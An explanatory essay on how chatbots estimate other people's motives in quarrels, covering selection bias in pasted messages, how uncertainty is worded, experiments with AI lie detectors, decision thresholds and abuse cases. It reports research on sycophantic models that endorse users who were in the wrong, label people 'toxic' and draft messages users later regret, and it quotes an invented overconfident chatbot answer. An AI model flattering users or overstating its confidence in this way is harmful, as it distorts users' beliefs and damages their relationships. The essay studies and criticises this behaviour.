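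A user who adds context to a message usually describes only their own view of a quarrel. This can mislead a model even when the user is honest, because they may not know what the other person was dealing with, and they naturally choose the messages that upset them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of colleagues are hostile, and that 40% of hostile colleagues' replies are curt, compared with 20% of other colleagues' replies. A user pastes in three curt replies from one colleague. If these were a random sample of that colleague's replies, each would double the odds of hostility, and together they would raise the odds from 1:19 to 8:19, a probability of about 30%.

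But suppose the user picked the three messages from 40 replies because they were curt. More than 99% of non-hostile colleagues would have sent at least three curt replies out of 40, and so would almost every hostile one. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so the probability of hostility stays at 5%. A model that doesn't account for how the user chose the messages would give a probability six times too high.

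All 40 replies would be much better evidence. If k of them are curt, the likelihood ratio is

(0.4 ÷ 0.2)^k × (0.6 ÷ 0.8)^(40 − k)

With 16 curt replies, the ratio is about 66 and the probability of hostility rises to 78%. With eight, the ratio is about 0.03 and the probability falls to 0.1%. These figures treat each reply as independent. One bad week could produce many curt replies, so the real probabilities would be less extreme.

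Conversation with the user can add another bias. Samanta and colleagues also showed models Reddit posts about conflicts, one piece at a time. Models that discussed the conflict with a simulated poster as the story unfolded favoured the poster more than models that only read the same material. They also played down the other person's reaction. The models were small and are now old, but people often describe a quarrel to a chatbot one detail at a time.

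A flattering model is also less likely to point out what is missing. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that such a model prompted users to consider the other person's perspective much less often than a model that didn't flatter them. Users may also add details that aren't about the other person. Fong and colleagues found that mentioning social anxiety made models more likely to suggest that the other person viewed the user favourably.

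None of the prompts described above can supply the missing side of the story. Christian and Mazor's blinded copy could compare two accounts because the researchers had written both. If a user provides only three curt replies out of 40, a model that calls them "Person D's evidence" still hasn't seen the other 37 replies.

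## How should an uncertain judgement of motive be worded and acted on?

Users judge how much to trust an answer by its wording, because they don't see the model's internal probabilities. Even a well-calibrated model can therefore mislead people if it words its answers more confidently than its estimates justify.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in AI answers with the models' internal probabilities. The 301 participants read answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to exam and trivia questions. In the first experiment, each answer came with the model's usual explanation, and participants estimated the chance that the answer was right. Their estimates were generally too high, and they struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones. A right answer had about a 60% chance of receiving a higher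 estimate than a wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing and 75% to 78% for the models' internal probabilities.

The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. The researchers picked questions from every level of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to easier questions would have expected better. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

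In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. People trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted them more when the explanations were longer, even though the extra length didn't help them spot wrong answers. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people gave better-calibrated estimates and told right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

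Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't help participants answer the exam questions, because they knew too little about the subjects to improve on an answer they doubted. But someone who asks a chatbot about a colleague can rely on what they already know about him if the answer is worded as uncertain.

### Do people believe an accusation?

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) found that people do not always believe an AI that tells them someone is lying. Its 373 participants each judged ten accounts of events such as a car accident, an operation or a missed deadline, half of them deceptive. Each account came with a verdict from an AI lie detector that the researchers had made up. The detector was right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% for others.

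Participants saw the detector's verdicts on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true) and answered on the same scale. Their answers were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the verdict when the detector labelled an account a lie, but only 5 points closer to "lie" when it labelled an account true. The gap between answers and verdicts widened as the detector's confidence rose, especially for lie verdicts. The researchers suggest that people overrate their own ability to spot lies and are wary of the social consequences of a false accusation.

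The gap widens partly because of the scale itself. Someone who ignored the detector and left the slider in the middle, where it started, would be about 5 points from a hesitant accusation and 45 points from a very confident one. So a wider gap doesn't prove that people found the confident accusation less believable.

Participants' final answers are a better test. The published gaps give a rough idea of those answers, because the detector's verdicts were on average about 25 points from the middle. The last column shows how far apart the answers should have been if people had trusted the detector exactly as much as its accuracy justified.

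| Detector's accuracy | Answer after "lie" | Answer after "true" | Difference | Justified difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | about −3 | about +17 | about 20 | 8 |
| 89% | about −8 | about +22 | about 30 | 78 |

By this estimate, people gave the nearly useless detector more than twice as much weight as they should have, and the good one less than half as much. Giving the good detector too little weight made their judgements less accurate. With its help, participants had a 76% chance of rating a true account as more believable than a false one, while the detector alone would have had a 90% chance.

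People don't automatically believe accusations, but they don't reliably ignore bad ones either. Their response also depends on whether they asked for the verdict. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues had 2,040 people each judge one statement about someone's weekend plans. Half the statements were lies. Participants earned a bonus for judging correctly, and an accusation could cost the statement's author money.

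Without any help, 19% of participants made an accusation. When everyone saw the verdict of a program that was right 67% of the time, 30% made one. Another group could buy the verdict for five pence, and about a third tried to. Of the buyers who received the verdict "lie", 85% made an accusation, compared with 40% of the people who saw that verdict without asking for it.

The researchers checked whether the buyers were more suspicious to begin with. In another group, people could ask for the verdict but never received it. Those who asked accused 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The verdict itself therefore seems to account for most of the buyers' higher accusation rate.

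Someone who pastes in a partner's message and asks "Is he lying?" is more like the buyers than the participants who had no choice. The program's "lie" verdicts were right 63% of the time in the experiment, and would be right less often where lies are rarer.

### Hearing that you are in the right

An answer about someone else's motives also affects how users see their own part in a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, preprint 2025, published in *Science* 2026) examined how often models take the user's side and what happens when they do.

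The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and since-replaced versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's past or planned actions 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. The researchers also selected 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of them. This selection made the human rate zero, so the models could not look stricter than people on this test. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users "49% more often" than people do, must mean percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero.

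Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026) quotes a letter to *Science* in which Shaoshuai Meng objected that online comments may be a poor standard, because people flatter each other in real life too. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict because users often treat AI as a neutral outsider. Such strangers' judgement seems the right standard for someone who wants to know what a message meant, since a friend who always takes their side is a poor judge of it.

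The *Science* version reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own past with a chatbot that took one of these approaches. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were on seven-point scales when the AI endorsed their behaviour.

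| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those with the flattering AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply changed the effect on participants' judgements. Participants who thought their adviser was objective were affected more. People also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again.

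The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. A neutral reply would have been a useful comparison, but the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A chatbot that avoids taking sides may therefore still seem to agree with the user unless it mentions how the other person might see things.

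Most of the measures were also of intentions, which people don't always act on. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) had participants decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, after talking to ChatGPT, another person or nobody. Neither kind of advice changed what they gave. Deciding on a donation is very different from deciding whether to apologise, but the result is a reason not to assume that people whose ratings shift will also act differently.

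Some evidence suggests that an AI's judgements of motive have real consequences. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025 for ones that could distort users' beliefs or lead users to hand over personal judgements and decisions to the AI. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of this. The risk to users' beliefs most often concerned what another person was thinking or feeling. In some conversations, Claude called people "toxic" or "narcissistic". Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

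Newer models may flatter less. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test on relationship advice, and Isley and colleagues found no extra leniency towards the user in three recent models. But training on users' ratings could reverse this. In conversations where users rated Claude's answers, Sharma and colleagues found that the risky ones received more approval than average.

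### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose the recipient of a message has to decide whether to treat a hostile motive as established, for example by making a formal complaint. Let p be the probability that the motive is real, F the harm from a false accusation, and M the harm from doing nothing when the motive is real.

A complaint is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pM. Complaining is the better choice when

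(1 − p)F < pM

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

The threshold depends only on how bad a false accusation is relative to a miss. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false accusation is nine times as bad, F is 9, M is 1 and the threshold is 90%.

A ratio like that is plausible for a curt message at work. As von Schenk and colleagues point out, a false accusation harms both the accused, whose reputation suffers, and the accuser, who is held accountable for it. Overlooking one hostile message may do little harm, because a colleague who really is hostile will probably show it again. In the office where "Fine. Do what you want." has a 17% chance of being hostile, the expected harm of a complaint is 0.83 × 9, or about 7.5, compared with 0.17 for letting the message go.

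A model's overconfidence does harm when it pushes an estimate past the user's threshold for acting. Suppose the real probability of hostility is 60% but the model's estimate is 95%. A user with a threshold of 90% will complain, with an expected loss of 3.6, when doing nothing would have had an expected loss of 0.6.

In other cases, failing to act could do more harm than acting needlessly. Suppose a woman's former partner writes to her, "You'll be sorry you did this", and there is a 15% chance that he means to be violent. Staying with a friend for a few days may prove an unnecessary nuisance, but being alone at home could be disastrous if he is violent. If being unprotected then is 9 times as bad as taking a needless precaution, the precaution is worth taking when the chance of violence is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, so she should go to her friend's. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is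 enough.

A 15% chance doesn't justify telling his employer that he is planning an attack. Once she is safe, that accusation would prevent little further harm, but it would do great damage if false. If that damage is rated 9 and the harm prevented is rated 1, the accusation is justified only when the chance that he is planning an attack is above 90%. Showing the police his exact words, without claiming to know what he meant, is closer to a precaution than to an accusation.

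Since different actions require different levels of confidence, a model should keep its estimate of the danger separate from its advice. If it tells her that the message is "probably nothing" because it is reluctant to accuse anyone, she may stay at home. If it exaggerates the danger to get her out of the house, she may make an accusation that the evidence doesn't support. It can avoid both mistakes by saying that violence is unlikely but that the risk is serious enough to justify staying elsewhere.

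### Rewriting an overconfident answer

A chatbot might tell the recipient of "Fine. Do what you want.":

> He's clearly angry. "Do what you want" is classic passive aggression, and the full stop after "Fine" confirms it. He's trying to make you feel guilty, so I'd apologise before this gets worse.

In the office from the first section, this would be wrong about five times out of six. It also moves from what he felt to what he intended, and then to an apology, without any new evidence. A better answer would be:

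> I can't tell what he meant from five words. Most likely he either doesn't mind (perhaps 35%) or still disagrees but has stopped arguing (30%). There's perhaps a 15% chance that he's angry and wants you to notice. The other 20% covers everything else, such as being in a hurry. Anger is more likely if he's usually warmer than this or has been avoiding you since. If he always writes this way, you can't infer much from the wording. You could ask him, "I'm planning to start on Monday. Is there anything you'd change?"

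The answer begins by stating its uncertainty, as the reworded explanations did in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. But it is about three times as long as the first answer, and participants in that experiment trusted longer explanations more without good reason. Adding six more possible motives might make a chatbot's answer sound better informed than it is.

The percentages are invented to roughly fit the office example, and a real chatbot would rarely have such good grounds for them. Sharma and colleagues found that false precision, meaning specific claims about things nobody can know, was the second most common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs. A model that can't justify 35% over 45% should use rougher terms, such as "most likely" and "about one in six". The user can still see from these which reading is most likely, and that it isn't anger.

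The suggested question asks about the plan because "Are you angry with me?" would reveal the suspicion and invite a denial. If a hostile colleague is half as likely as one who isn't hostile to send a friendly, practical reply, receiving one lowers the chance that he is hostile from 17% to about 10%. If he objects to the plan, the recipient learns something useful whatever his motive.

Anthropic gives a real example of judging the wording of texts separately from the feelings behind them. A user asked whether their own texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user pushed back, while Opus 4.7 explained that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts during the conversation.

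### When caution fails a victim of abuse

Answers like the rewritten one could do harm if a chatbot always gave them. Suppose a woman's partner reads her messages, keeps her wages, stops her from seeing friends and threatens her when she talks about leaving. She shows a chatbot his text, "I only check because I worry about you," and it lists several possible motives, most of them kind. The next day she shows it another text and gets another list.

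Each list might be reasonable if the text came from a stranger. Together, the lists give her the message she probably gets from her partner already, that she is reading too much into things. She may stop asking, and lose one of the few places where she could talk about it. Failing to recognise a bad motive is very harmful here, and a chatbot that hedges every time makes that failure more likely.

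But always hedging is also poor calibration. Suppose 5% of comparable partners are abusive, and each of the four things she has described is five times as likely from an abusive partner as from any other, even given the other three. Together they multiply the odds of abuse by 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625, from 1:19 to 625:19, which is a probability of 97%. A chatbot that still answers "it could be many things" is as badly calibrated as one that finds abuse in a single curt text. It has to judge the text together with everything else she has told it.

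All four pieces of evidence come from one person, so they may all be wrong together. Some people who control their partners also describe themselves as the victim. If there is a 10% chance that her account is seriously wrong, the model can't be much more than 90% sure.

The chatbot can still be firm about behaviour. It can say "If he keeps your wages and threatens you when you talk of leaving, that is abuse, whatever his reasons" without knowing his motive. The statement holds even if he sincerely believes he is protecting her. It also remains true if her account turns out to be wrong, because the judgement is conditional on that account.

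She also does not have to prove anything before she gets help. The chatbot should offer her the number of a domestic abuse helpline, and advice on contacting it without her partner finding out, the first time she describes the threats, even if it is still unsure what his latest text meant. Offering these does almost no harm if she turns out not to need them.
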